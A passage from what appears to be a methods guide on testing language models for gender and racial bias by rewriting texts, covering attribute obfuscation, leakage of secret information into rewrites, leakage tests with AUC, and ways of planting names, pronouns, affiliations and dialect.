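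Here a is the evidence from the job-related content of the biography, and λ(z) is a constant for each gender, equal to the logarithm of P(z | nurse) / P(z | surgeon) in the training data. The formula holds under three conditions, which no real model meets exactly: the rewriter changes only gender, gender and the job-related content are independent within each occupation, and the model's probabilities match its training data.

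Suppose λ is 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men. If the described work fits both jobs equally well, a is 0, and the model gives "nurse" a probability of 62% for Margaret and 38% for Martin, so it answers "nurse" for her and "surgeon" for him. If the rewriter adds hints of nursing that raise a to 2, the probabilities are 92% and 82%, and the answer is "nurse" for both. If the text names the occupation and a rises to 5, both probabilities are above 98% and less than one percentage point apart. The model depends on gender to the same extent in all three cases, but a tester who records only the answers would find a difference only in the first. A tester who can see the probabilities should compare the log-odds, which differ by exactly 1 each time.

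The middle case is the most worrying. The prompt forbids only explicit disclosure, and adding hints is an easy way to make sure that a text keeps a property. A search for the words "nurse" and "surgeon" will catch open disclosure, but the rewriter might change "patient support" to "bedside care", which a word search would miss.

### Whether models can keep a secret out of their prose

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. The word never appeared in any story, but its theme often did. For example, a model whose secret was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

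To measure this, Holtzman and West showed a second call of the same model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. If the secrets had not affected the stories, the second call would have been right about half the time. For five of the seven models tested, it was right 64% to 79% of the time. For the other two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was right 42% and 45% of the time, which is also a sign of influence because it differs from 50%.

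Stronger instructions caused a different problem. When the prompt told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the word, the reader's accuracy fell below 50% for six of the seven models, and as low as 9% for GPT-5.4. The models avoided the secret so strongly that their stories resembled it less than an unrelated story did. In one story whose secret was "patience", a man hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety. If a tester notices hints of nursing in the rewrites and forbids them altogether, a nurse's biography will probably read like a surgeon's, which breaks the requirement to keep S true.

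How far this carries over to rewriting is uncertain. The secrets were single words unrelated to the story. Rewriting also allows much less freedom than storytelling, and leakage was lower in more constrained tasks. Short jokes showed none, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was, and five-paragraph essays showed clear leakage for only one of the five models tested on them. On the other hand, the secret in a rewriting test is about the text, and the prompt demands that the text reflect it, so the rewriter has more reason to use it than a storyteller has to use an unrelated word. For all five models tested both ways, the reader was more accurate when the secret was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, the separate instructions that a developer gives a model. The reader's accuracy rose from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek V3.2. The OOC template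 puts the secret directly above the text, so a tester who sends the whole template as one user message is using the placement that leaked more.

Using a smaller model as the rewriter isn't a promising way to avoid leakage. Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 84% accuracy for the 70-billion version. But *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025), which studied the influence of irrelevant words in a prompt, found that its smallest model leaked less but also wrote less varied text that took less account of context. A rewriter that ignores context will rewrite biographies poorly. Smaller models may not even reduce every kind of leakage. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), the emotional tone of a prompt affected unrelated output less often in larger models of the same family. Reading the rewrites won't reliably catch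 leakage either, because Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that ordinary outputs can carry traces of protected information that a reader wouldn't notice.

### Checking whether the rewriter has strengthened the answer

A rewritten biography of a nurse should contain some evidence of nursing, because the original did. The tester therefore needs to check whether S, here the occupation, is easier to predict from the rewrite than from the original. One way is to give both texts to a separate model, each in a fresh context, ask for the occupation, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer. If the probability is higher for the rewrites on average, the rewriter has added hints.

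This comparison can mislead because gender is itself a clue to occupation. Hiding it makes a female nurse's occupation harder to guess, which can offset the effect of the hints that the rewriter added. It is fairer to compare texts about people of the same gender, such as Maria's biography and Margaret's. The separate model should also be capable. Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, while DeepSeek matched its own 78% of the time, so a rewriter that checks its own texts may miss hints that the model under test will pick up.

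The two-story test can be adapted to isolate the effect of the secret. The tester has the rewriter write Margaret's biography twice, once with "nurse" as the secret information and once with "surgeon", and asks a reader which one was written with "nurse". Both texts come from the same original and convey the same gender, so if the reader is right much more or much less than half the time over many biographies, the secret is affecting the text. The tester has to show each pair in both orders, because when Holtzman and West tried a single order, DeepSeek chose the first story 76% of the time, regardless of which one contained the secret.

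It also helps to know which words are responsible. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to audit generated biographies of chief executives and cooks. The model had to flag demographic leaks and stereotyped language, quoting the phrase behind each flag. It also scored how well each biography fitted the occupation, and every one received 5 out of 5. This was a good result in that study, but in a rewriting test a perfect score could equally mean that the rewriter had filled the text with hints, so the score is informative only when compared with the original text's score.

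### When the secret is a guess

OOC prompting has to work on new cases, where nobody has recorded S, such as the occupation. The model therefore guesses S from the original text and uses the guess as the secret information. Cotta and Maddison did this for the biographies, comments and clinical notes. They reasoned that the guess only needs to be correlated with the true S. When they used the true S to measure bias, the bias still fell in most cases.

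For biographies, S is the occupation, so the guess is the model's ordinary answer, which may already depend on gender. The SI-bias here is the largest gap between men and women in the same occupation. With standard prompting, it was 10 percentage points for gpt-4-turbo, 16 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 17 for Llama 3 70B. These figures are imprecise because each came from only 200 biographies, about 50 for each combination of gender and occupation, but the gaps are large enough to matter.

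Suppose a collection contains biographies of 100 male and 100 female surgeons, and the model correctly identifies 90 of the men and 75 of the women as surgeons. For the other 25 women, the rewriter receives the secret information that they are nurses and is strictly instructed to make the text match. It might change "weight loss surgery" to "care of weight loss surgery patients". The same happens to the other 10 men. If the hints are strong enough, the model will answer "nurse" for both the female and the male version of each of these 35 biographies. No answer then differs within any pair, so the test finds no effect of gender, even though the model's accuracy on surgeons differs by 15 percentage points between men and women. The test misses this bias because it was already in the secret information when the pairs were made. Comparing the model's answers with the true occupation, as Cotta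 and Maddison did, would still reveal it, but comparing the two versions of each biography would not.

To check for this, the tester can compare the model's guesses with the truth on texts whose S is known, separately for men and women in each occupation. If the model mistakes female surgeons for nurses more often than male surgeons, its guesses are unsafe to use. Where the truth is unknown, the tester can swap the gender of the names and pronouns in the original and ask for S again, and if the guess changes, it depended on gender.

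Most testers can avoid guessing S because they can choose cases where it is recorded, whereas someone who uses OOC prompting as a remedy must take cases as they come. For example, the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues come with occupations, and a résumé usually states the applicant's experience. If S is unknown, the tester can run the procedure once with each possible value and see whether the conclusion changes.

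Secret information can introduce gender cues even when it is correct. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models short scenes such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. The models answered "female" 34.8% of the time when the scene mentioned a concept associated with women, compared with 14.2% when it didn't. Averaged over all concepts, the shift was 73% as large when the person had no connection to the concept as when they did, for example by shopping at the store. The concepts included occupations, so a prompt that mentions a nurse may lead the rewriter to add feminine details, even in the version meant to hide gender. The scenes were a sentence long and eight of the nine models were small, so the effect on a full biography could well be weaker.

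### Rewriting without a secret

Matton and colleagues kept the occupation fixed without telling the rewriter what it was. The rewriter, Claude Opus, changed the pronouns, gendered nouns, titles and first names in biographies of attorneys and paralegals, including names in email addresses, and could declare an edit infeasible. A second model, Claude Sonnet, judged each result using only the input, the rewrite and the target gender. If a rewrite failed, Claude Opus had one chance to correct it. The rewrites then went through five automatic checks, including a search for occupation words, a search for gender markers that disagreed with the target, and a check that the length was 0.75 to 1.30 times that of the original. The researchers discarded any rewrites that failed.

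They also removed the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal" from the biographies, since these make the task trivial. This is the disclosure problem again, but here the original author disclosed the information. A tester who skips this step will find little bias in any model, however good the rewriter is.

On the same biographies, they also ran OOC prompting with the model's own guess as the secret. It was slightly less accurate than averaging over the constrained edits, at 68.4% against 69.2%. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of the secret information, because the OOC rewrites came from six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters and the constrained edits came from a far stronger one.

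A rewriter that is not allowed to change the job description doesn't need to know the job, so it can't affect the result by leaking the job or guessing it wrong. But it also leaves more of the implicit cues in place. If it can edit only names, titles and gendered words, it might change Maria to Martin and a women's choir to a men's choir, but it would leave a career break after the birth of twins unchanged. Discarding failed rewrites also limits the test to biographies that are easy to convert. A rewriter that is meant to change more needs to be told more about what must stay the same, and the tester has to check more carefully how it used that information.

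## Removing the attribute and testing for traces

If obfuscation leaves a trace of the original gender, the trace can end up in both the male and the female version and weaken the contrast between them. If Maria's biography still reads like a woman's after obfuscation, the version about Martin contains cues to both genders, and the test will probably understate how much gender affects the answer. Traces do more harm if the tester also uses the obfuscated text as a gender-neutral version, because the model under test may treat it as a woman's biography.

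### Which cues reveal the attribute

| Cue | Example | Possible neutral version | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | she, his | they, their | readers may think "they" means several people |
| Title | Mrs Okafor | Mx Okafor | "Mx" is rare and may suggest a non-binary person |
| Name | Maria | M., or "this person" | a surname left in place may still suggest ethnicity |
| Kinship | her husband | their spouse | a mention of marriage may itself suggest a woman |
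| Occupation | actress, midwife | performer; none for midwife | the job may be the fact that has to stay |
| Club or college | a sorority, Howard University | a student society, a university | the general term drops a fact that may matter |
| Place | a street in a mostly Black neighbourhood | a street in the city | the location may matter to the decision |
| Writing style | dialect, slang, "queue" | plain standard English | nearly every sentence may have to change |

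A short list of words covers most of the cues at the top of the table, while those at the bottom depend on context and on what the reader knows about the world. In *Bias Aware AI*, a student report, Saran and George removed only the word-list cues from 26,661 New York Times obituaries. They replaced titles with "Mx.", pronouns with "they", names with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones. A classifier based only on word counts still got the person's gender right 89.2% of the time, compared with 82% for always guessing "male".

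In these obituaries, "Harvard" and "heart attack" pointed to men and "breast cancer" to women. "Air" also pointed to men, because 64% of its uses in men's obituaries were in military phrases such as "air force", compared with 10% in women's. Deleting "air" everywhere would damage phrases such as "fresh air", and deleting only "air force" would still remove information about the person's career.

Which cues matter most also depends on the attribute. For example, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that on Singaporean résumés without names, a model inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages listed and gender mainly from hobbies and activities.

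### Four ways to treat a cue

Suppose the rewriter has to hide the gender in "She sings in a women's choir and lives in Leeds with her husband."

*Blanking out* the cues gives "[…] sings in a […] choir and lives in Leeds with […]." This adds no wording, but the result doesn't look like an ordinary biography, and the model under test may react to the gaps. *Neutral replacement* replaces each cue with a word that fits anyone, as in "They sing in a choir and live in Leeds with their spouse." *Generalising* uses broader terms, so the choir becomes "a music group" and the husband "a relative". *Rewriting the whole passage* might give "Home is Leeds, shared with a spouse, and free evenings go to choral singing." Only this last method can remove cues in the writing style, but it also gives the rewriter the most freedom to change other things.

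Alexander and colleagues replaced every masculine term in their recommendation letters with its feminine counterpart, so that all the letters appeared to be about women. They feared that the neutral "they" would disrupt the grammar. Their method hides the applicant's gender as well as a neutral word does, but testers can't use the resulting letters as gender-neutral versions.

Removing an attribute can also create a new cue. When the project that Saran and George describe replaced "actor" and "actress" with "performer", the classifier began to treat "performer" as a sign of a woman, presumably because acting is more common in the women's biographies than in the men's. Blanks can be cues too. The editor built for *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a neutral word where its table has one and a blank where it doesn't. It blanked some feminine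 pronouns more often than masculine ones, so a reader who noticed this could take a blank as a hint that the person was a woman.

*Beyond PII* (2025) compared several ways of editing short texts from which a model could infer something personal about the writer. Rewrites by ChatGPT prevented the inference in 50% of the texts. Rescriber, a tool that edits only the details it recognises as personal, did so in 24% when it replaced those details and 12% when it made them more abstract. Those two figures cover only the 78% of texts in which Rescriber recognised anything, so its overall success rate was lower. Finding the right cue mattered as much as the editing method. One participant tried to hide a writer's level of education by removing "career-wise" but left "MBA".

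### Letting a model rewrite the whole passage

In *GenWriter*, Soundararajan and Delany (2025) tried to make biographies of nurses and surgeons less gendered by borrowing phrasing from biographies of the other gender. Their system turned sentences from 500 biographies into templates, such as "[Name] graduated with honours in [Year]". To rewrite a sentence about a woman, it looked in men's biographies for the most similar template on the same subject, such as education, and OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in her details. If no template was similar enough, the system left the sentence unchanged.

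They then trained an occupation classifier on 300 biographies rewritten in this way and tested it on 9,764 others. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of men and women in an occupation whom the classifier identified correctly. After training on the original biographies, the gap was 9 percentage points for nurses and 8 for surgeons. GenWriter reduced these gaps to 1 and 3 points. When GPT-4o alone rewrote the biographies and was told to write as someone of the other gender would, the gaps fell only to 5 and 7 points. Soundararajan and Delany noticed that GPT-4o alone tended to add words such as "skilled" and "dedicated", which appear in lists of gendered language.

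These percentages measure the drop in the bias that a classifier learned from the rewritten biographies, and with gaps this small and a training set of 300, the exact figures mean little. They don't measure how well GenWriter hides gender, since it deliberately kept names and pronouns. Even without names and pronouns, borrowed phrasing may not hide gender. If every man's biography used women's phrasing and every woman's used men's, a reader who knew this could reverse the usual guess. Soundararajan and Delany didn't test whether gender could still be inferred from the phrasing. A tester would also have to clean up GenWriter's output, which contains unfilled slots such as "[University]" where the borrowed template needed a fact that wasn't in the biography.

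In *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, Barker and Kazakov (2025) focused mainly on writing style that could reveal a reviewer's country. They used 10,000 reviews of Disneyland parks by people from ten countries. They removed names of people and places, had an early ChatGPT model rewrite the reviews in four styles, and trained a new classifier on each version to guess the country. Always guessing the most common country would have been right 25% of the time.

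| Version of the reviews | Accuracy at guessing the country |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% |
| Names removed | 47.5% |
| Simplified | 39.2% |
| Formal | 36.9% |
| Rewritten as if by an Englishman | 35.6% |
| Neutral English without cues to nationality | 32.9% |

Removing names achieved little because much of the information was in ordinary words. About 13% of British reviews contained "queue", compared with 1% of American ones. Rewriting every review to sound English worked almost as well as asking for neutral English, because a cue that appears in every text can't be used to tell the writers apart. Alexander and colleagues could make every applicant a woman for the same reason.

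The rewrites were limited to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), while the originals had up to 100 words, so some of the fall probably came from the texts being shorter. But the limit was the same for all four styles, so it doesn't easily explain why neutral English did better than simplification. Barker and Kazakov also found that some words became more informative after rewriting. These included "Matterhorn", a ride at the Californian park, which the name removal had missed, and "Paris", which it had deleted but the formal rewrites brought back.

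### Models that add a gender nobody mentioned

A rewriter can also add cues that were never in the text. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ProText*, using 640 short texts by 100 writers. Each text refers to a person by a name, an occupation, a title or a kinship term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each text into journalism or make it funnier. Neither prompt mentioned gender.

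When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, and the choice followed stereotypes. For example, a social worker with no pronoun in the original became "her" and "the nice lady". When a description suggested neither gender, the models chose "he" more often than "she". They also made assumptions about couples. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", which made Eli a woman.

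These were ordinary requests to models that are now old, so the results don't show how often a current rewriter would do this when told to hide gender. But any further editing of an obfuscated text carries the same risk. If a tester asks a model to smooth out the awkward sentences in M.'s biography, it may restore a gender, usually "she" for a nurse. The models also sometimes took singular "they" as a plural, so that one roofer became "these guys". A search for "he" and "she" would miss both "these guys" and "lady".

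### The leakage test

A *leakage test* measures how much information about the attribute remains after obfuscation. The tester has the rewriter obfuscate texts whose attribute is known, trains a new classifier to predict the original attribute from some of the rewritten texts, and tests it on the rest. If one original has several rewrites, they must all be in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise the person instead of the attribute. The tester also asks a strong language model and human readers to guess the attribute from the rewritten texts.

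The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of correct guesses, but it misleads when one group is larger. Alexander and colleagues deleted the most revealing words from their letters and retrained their classifiers. The accuracy of Llama 2, an older open model, rose from 61% to 69% because it had learned to answer "male" every time, and 69% of the letters were for men. A leakage test can show that traces exist but can't prove that there are none. Llama 2 failed to detect any in these letters, yet a smaller model trained on them still did slightly better than chance.

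The *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", isn't affected by unequal group sizes or by how high a score has to be before the classifier answers "male". It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman, with ties counting as half. Suppose two men score 0.9 and 0.6, and two women score 0.7 and 0.2. The man has the higher score in three of the four possible man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate men from women, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly.

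A small test can easily miss a slight trace. With 200 test texts, half about men and half about women, random guessing will usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57%.

#### Why the classifier has to be new

A classifier trained on the original texts can fail on the rewritten ones even when traces of gender remain. It learns to rely on "she", "Mrs" and first names, because these are enough, and is unlikely to learn subtler cues. It also can't learn cues that only the rewriting creates. Suppose the rewriter tends to change "husband" to "spouse" and "wife" to "partner". A classifier trained on the rewrites would quickly learn that "spouse" points to a woman, while one trained on the originals would treat both words as neutral.

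Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found traces of gender in German résumés that language models had written for named applicants. Even with names removed and gendered word forms neutralised, a new classifier could identify the applicant's gender with an AUC of at least 0.90 for two commercial models, largely because the models tended to use different words for "specialist" when writing about women and men. The résumés carried almost no trace of whether the name was German or Turkish. The source data did not include gender, so the models had introduced the cue after seeing the name. A model that is given the name "Maria" when rewriting a text to hide gender could introduce similar cues.

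An earlier result shows that a classifier can miss traces of an attribute even when it has trained on the altered data. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, worked with a system's internal numerical representations of tweets instead of rewritten text. They trained the system to make a classifier fail at detecting the author's race, until that classifier was right only 49% of the time. A new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same data, was right 56% of the time, because the system had learned to defeat one particular classifier. The same can happen if a tester keeps adjusting the removal prompt until one classifier fails, so the final check needs a classifier that wasn't used during the adjustments.

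#### Low scores that don't mean the attribute has gone

Accuracy also misleads when the reader is confidently wrong. In a test on medical case descriptions, Duong and colleagues replaced each cue to the patient's sex with its opposite instead of blanking it, so that "she" became "he". The reader, GPT-4o-mini, was misled about the sex of 74% of the patients, so by accuracy this looked like the best protection of the methods compared. But the AUC was 0.18, further from 0.5 than with blanking. An AUC well below 0.5 is as much a sign of leakage as one well above it, because a reader could recover the sex by reversing each guess. When Duong and colleagues told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%.

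Texts about several people need separate scores for the first person mentioned and for the others. In court judgments with the names removed, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.98 for the first person and 0.32 for everyone else, because the model tended to assign the first person's sex to the others. Combining the two groups gave 0.53, which would have looked like almost perfect obfuscation.

Changing the reader is less likely to reverse the ranking of two methods than to change whether the difference between them is statistically significant. When Duong and colleagues switched between three families of models, the result of the significance test changed in 124 of 504 comparisons, but the order of the methods reversed in only five. The order of the answer options also affects a model's guess, so the tester should ask once with "male" first and once with "female" first.

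A trained classifier and a prompted model can detect different traces. A classifier trained on hundreds of labelled rewrites can pick up a slight preference for one word, which a model given a single text would probably miss. A prompted model can use knowledge of the world. In the project that Saran and George describe, Llama 2 guessed that one person was a man because he had played in the second division of Russian football. For a rewriting test, the most relevant model to prompt is the one being tested, since a cue that it can't detect is unlikely to affect its answers. But a cue may still influence a model that answers "I can't tell", so asking the model isn't enough on its own.

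### How much remains after rewriting

*Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether prompted rewriting leaves traces of an attribute. The attribute was sentiment, rather than gender or race, and the texts were 2,000 Amazon reviews, about half of them positive. GPT-4 first listed the parts of a review that revealed whether the writer was pleased, then rewrote the review without them. A classifier trained on the original reviews and tested on other originals had an accuracy of 0.885. A classifier trained and tested on GPT-4's rewrites still reached 0.757.

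When GPT-4 rewrote the reviews in a single step, the accuracy was 0.824, which supports finding the cues before changing them. Plain paraphrase gave 0.899, so rewriting alone did not hide the attribute. Three people followed the same two steps as GPT-4, and the accuracy on their rewrites was 0.800. They edited only 152 reviews, and the margin of error of 0.145 is too large to tell whether they did better or worse than the model.

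Sentiment is hard to remove because it runs through a whole review. If a customer writes that a camera broke after a week, the review will still be negative however neutrally it is worded. Gender is easier to remove to the extent that pronouns and names carry it, but the rest of a text can also reveal it.

In medical case descriptions, a language model can still guess the patient's sex better than chance after gendered words are removed. Duong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,249 descriptions edited in several ways. Its AUC was 0.89 when only the usual identifying details were missing, 0.74 when gendered words were blanked out, and 0.72 when they were replaced with either neutral words or broader terms. Having a language model paraphrase the text gave about 0.73, although this changed roughly half of the characters and the word-based methods changed only 1% to 2%. The comparison is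 approximate because the paraphrasing started from a different version of the text, but it gives no sign that heavier rewriting hides more. Much of the remaining evidence may be medical, such as a pregnancy, which a rewriter can't keep without revealing the patient's sex.

### The lowest leakage a tester can expect

Even perfect obfuscation won't bring the AUC down to 0.5 if facts that have to stay in the text are associated with the attribute. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) estimated the lowest AUC achievable in practice for police reports. They built a system that hides race from prosecutors deciding whether to charge a suspect, and a district attorney's office in a large American county used it on about 400 felony cases.

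The system masks mentions of race, hair and eye colour, places, and names, including those of police officers, since a prosecutor may remember which neighbourhood an officer patrols. It replaces each with a label such as "[Victim 1]" instead of a black bar, so that the prosecutor can still follow who did what to whom. It does not mask "black" in "black jacket", where the word doesn't refer to race. On 30 reports marked up by hand, it found 97% of what it should have masked, and 93% of what it masked was correct.

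A member of the research team tested for traces by reading the masked reports in pairs. The reader knew that exactly one report in each pair involved a Black suspect and tried to pick it out. The share of correct picks, which measures the AUC directly, was 0.70. Judging the reports one at a time gave 0.65, and a model given only the alleged offences reached 0.63. Prosecutors need to know the alleged offence to make a decision, so masking can't be expected to bring the AUC much below 0.63. With this many cases, the difference between 0.63 and the reader's 0.70 could be due to chance.

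A classifier trained on the masked reports reached 0.75, although the reader's result alone would make the masking look almost perfect. Part of the classifier's advantage over the offence-only model may have come from the suspect's age and sex and other case details, which that model didn't have. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accepted that the classifier seemed to be picking up subtle cues and that a prosecutor might notice some of them too. A single reader from the research team is also a weak stand-in for experienced prosecutors. The masking still removed a lot of information about race, since a model given the full reports without direct statements of the suspect's race reached 0.92.

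The pilot found no clear effect on charging rates, as expected, because the researchers had found little sign of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions. It was not a true randomised trial because, although the researchers selected cases at random, supervisors could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the masked review. California law has required race-blind charging since January 2025. Prosecutors must make a first decision from a file with race removed before they review the full evidence, although offices may exclude some classes of crime.

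The same reasoning gives a floor for the AUC on biographies, where the rewriter has to preserve the occupation. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a collection are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. A classifier that uses only the occupation then has an AUC of 0.80. If each man is paired with each woman, the man is the surgeon and the woman the nurse in 64% of pairs, and the two have the same occupation in 32%, which count as half. A tester who finds an AUC of 0.80 on the obfuscated biographies might blame the rewriter for traces that come entirely from the occupation.

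The tester can run the leakage test separately for nurses and surgeons, so that the classifier can't use occupation to predict gender. If the texts must also keep other facts, such as a surgeon's specialty, the tester can train a second classifier on those facts alone and use its AUC as the baseline. If the first classifier scores clearly higher on the rewritten texts, the tester can check the words it relies on most for traces the rewriter missed.

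## Planting an attribute and checking that it is noticed

Once the biography no longer reveals a gender, the tester has to add one back. The word or detail that does this usually conveys other information too. It may also be too subtle for the model under test to detect, in which case the male and female versions are effectively the same text to the model.

### What else each cue conveys

| Way of planting | Example | What else it may convey |
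|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "M. is a Black woman" | that the writer thought race and gender mattered here |
| Pronoun or title | she; Mrs | "Mrs" suggests marriage |
| Name | Lakisha, Emily | social class, age, religion, nationality |
| Affiliation | treasurer of a Black nurses' association | leadership, political commitment |
| Dialect | "I been having tremors for a week" | informality, region, schooling |

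Pronouns are the best cue for gender because nearly every biography contains them and they convey little else. English has no cue for race that is as unobtrusive, so the tester has to choose among the other cues.

A stated label is unambiguous, but it can have a much larger effect than a subtler cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of telling seven models about a user's age, gender or race. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute when the user's message stated the attribute, but in only one when the system prompt gave just a name. The researchers suspect that a model takes a stated attribute as a request to tailor its answer. A label inside a biography is less likely to have that effect, since it describes someone other than the user, but it still looks odd because few biographies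 call their subject "a white man". *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that labels may also trigger more stereotypes than names, because training data ties them more directly to claims about groups.

#### Names

Names convey social class along with race, a problem long known from correspondence experiments. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) cites the sociologist Gaddis, among others, on this point. The names in the paper's own lists also convey other attributes. The Black women's names include both Ernestine and Jamyah, which suggest different generations, and the white names include Shlomo and Niamh, which suggest a religion or a country.

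The usual remedy is to use many names per group, so that no single name's associations dominate. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) used 50 for each combination of gender and race or ethnicity. This doesn't help if most of a group's names share the same association, such as with a lower social class. Even when different lists of names give similar results, it is hard to tell whether the names signal the intended group. Tonneau and colleagues took names from three sources with little overlap and measured how far each set shifted a model's answers from those it gave without a name. The shifts were almost identical across sources (correlation about 0.99). But Black and white names also shifted the answers almost identically, so most of the effect probably came from adding any name.

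Some attribute values have no suitable names. Weeber and colleagues looked for names that would signal a non-binary person but found only names that men and women share, so they relabelled the group "unisex".

#### Affiliations

An affiliation fits naturally into a résumé, but a matching one for the comparison résumé can be hard to find. A women's choir can become a men's choir, but changing a Black nurses' association to a white nurses' association would suggest something quite different about the nurse. Using a general nurses' association for the white version leaves race unstated. A tester can at least keep the role the same, for example by making both applicants treasurer.

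#### Dialect

Dialect can reveal bias that a stated label doesn't. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but made negative judgements when only the dialect of a text implied it. Haq and Saldías (2026) explain in *Dialect vs Demographics* that the gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. This suggests that the training changed the models' responses to the label more than their responses to the dialect.

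Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, and again found that stating the user's race and writing in dialect had different effects. The models refused more requests when told that the user was Black. Writing the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) reduced refusals to almost zero but led to more negative content on sensitive topics. The study measured refusals and the content of answers, not how the models judged the speaker, so it doesn't show whether the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found has declined.

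These effects may partly reflect formality rather than dialect. The AAVE instruction began "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" response, while the standard one was a plain request. A model might respond differently to an informal request in any dialect. Tonneau and colleagues kept closer to the original by having a model translate each prompt literally into AAVE. A native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two. Even so, the AAVE versions scored lower on a measure of reading difficulty, and reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. A tester who uses dialect should therefore add a version in informal standard English. Dialect also suits only texts in the person's own words, such as a personal statement, because dialect in a biography would indicate the biographer's attributes rather than the subject's.

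### Free rewriting and exact insertion

The OOC adding prompt lets the rewriter change direct and indirect references throughout the text. The result can be more natural than a biography with one inserted word, but the rewriter also selects the details that present the subject as a man or a Black woman. Weeber and colleagues cite a comparison in which user profiles written by language models contained far more racial markers and culturally coded language than those written by people. Such details, like rugby added to every man's biography, can themselves change the answers.

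One way to limit this is to give the model only a small part of the job. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) assign language models individual subtasks in preparing training data, so that the models' own biases don't re-enter the text. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to planting. For this benchmark, they took existing test items about one attribute, such as gender, and added others, such as race and age, making 479,066 new items to test whether a model's result on an item still holds after the addition.

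For each new item, GPT-5.2 receives the original text and a phrase, such as "older", that it must use verbatim. It returns only the edits, each made up of a string to find and its replacement. The string to find must occur exactly once in the text, so that the location of the edit is clear. For items that a model has to continue or reply to, the replacement must be the original string with the phrase inserted and nothing else changed. For example, "The female employee was promoted" becomes "The older female employee was promoted". A short program can confirm that an edit follows this rule, whereas a person would have to read a free rewrite to check it. When an item compares two people, both receive the same phrase, so the addition doesn't create a new difference between them.

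A separate call to GPT-5.2 then rejects texts with biological impossibilities, contradictions between gender and a family role or between age and a role, and insertions that break the sentence. For example, "The child female employee was promoted" follows the insertion rule but fails this check. The instruction covers only impossible results, and a tester should keep that limit, because rejecting unusual ones such as male midwives would remove the cases in which a stereotype is most likely to affect the answer.

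Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the insertions failed the check, so it is unclear whether some groups lost more items than others. Experts reviewed a random 10% of the items that passed and accepted 93.5% of them. If that rate holds throughout, about 31,000 flawed items remain in the benchmark. The same model inserted the phrases and checked them, which may have let some errors through.

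To test whether adding any word would change the results, Zhang and colleagues inserted "standing" in place of a race on a multiple-choice task. They scored five models with F1, a measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 1. On average, "Black" raised the score by 0.10 and "white" by 0.02, while "standing" lowered it by 0.01. The effect of "Black" therefore doesn't seem to come just from adding a word. Its size is less certain, because in the benchmark's main results for the same kind of task, "Black" changed no model's score by more than 0.03.

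Exact insertion can make a text sound unnatural. In one item about a college counsellor advising a man and a woman, it puts "Asian" four times into two sentences, although race has nothing to do with the question. The method also only adds words, so it can't turn a women's choir into a men's choir, and it works best on a text that the tester has already obfuscated. For a biography, a constrained edit like that of Matton and colleagues is a workable compromise, with the tester supplying the exact replacements for both versions.

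### Planting every value in the same text

The tester should plant every value, including the original one, in the same obfuscated text. Maria's original biography can't serve as the female version, because it still contains whatever the obfuscation removed. The planted cues should also match in kind and number. If the female version has a name, six pronouns and a husband, the male version should have a name, six pronouns and a wife.

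If one version is impossible, the tester should drop every version of that text. For example, if a biography mentions a pregnancy that the obfuscation missed, the male version fails the check. If the female version stays in the test, the women's texts will include a kind of biography that the men's don't.

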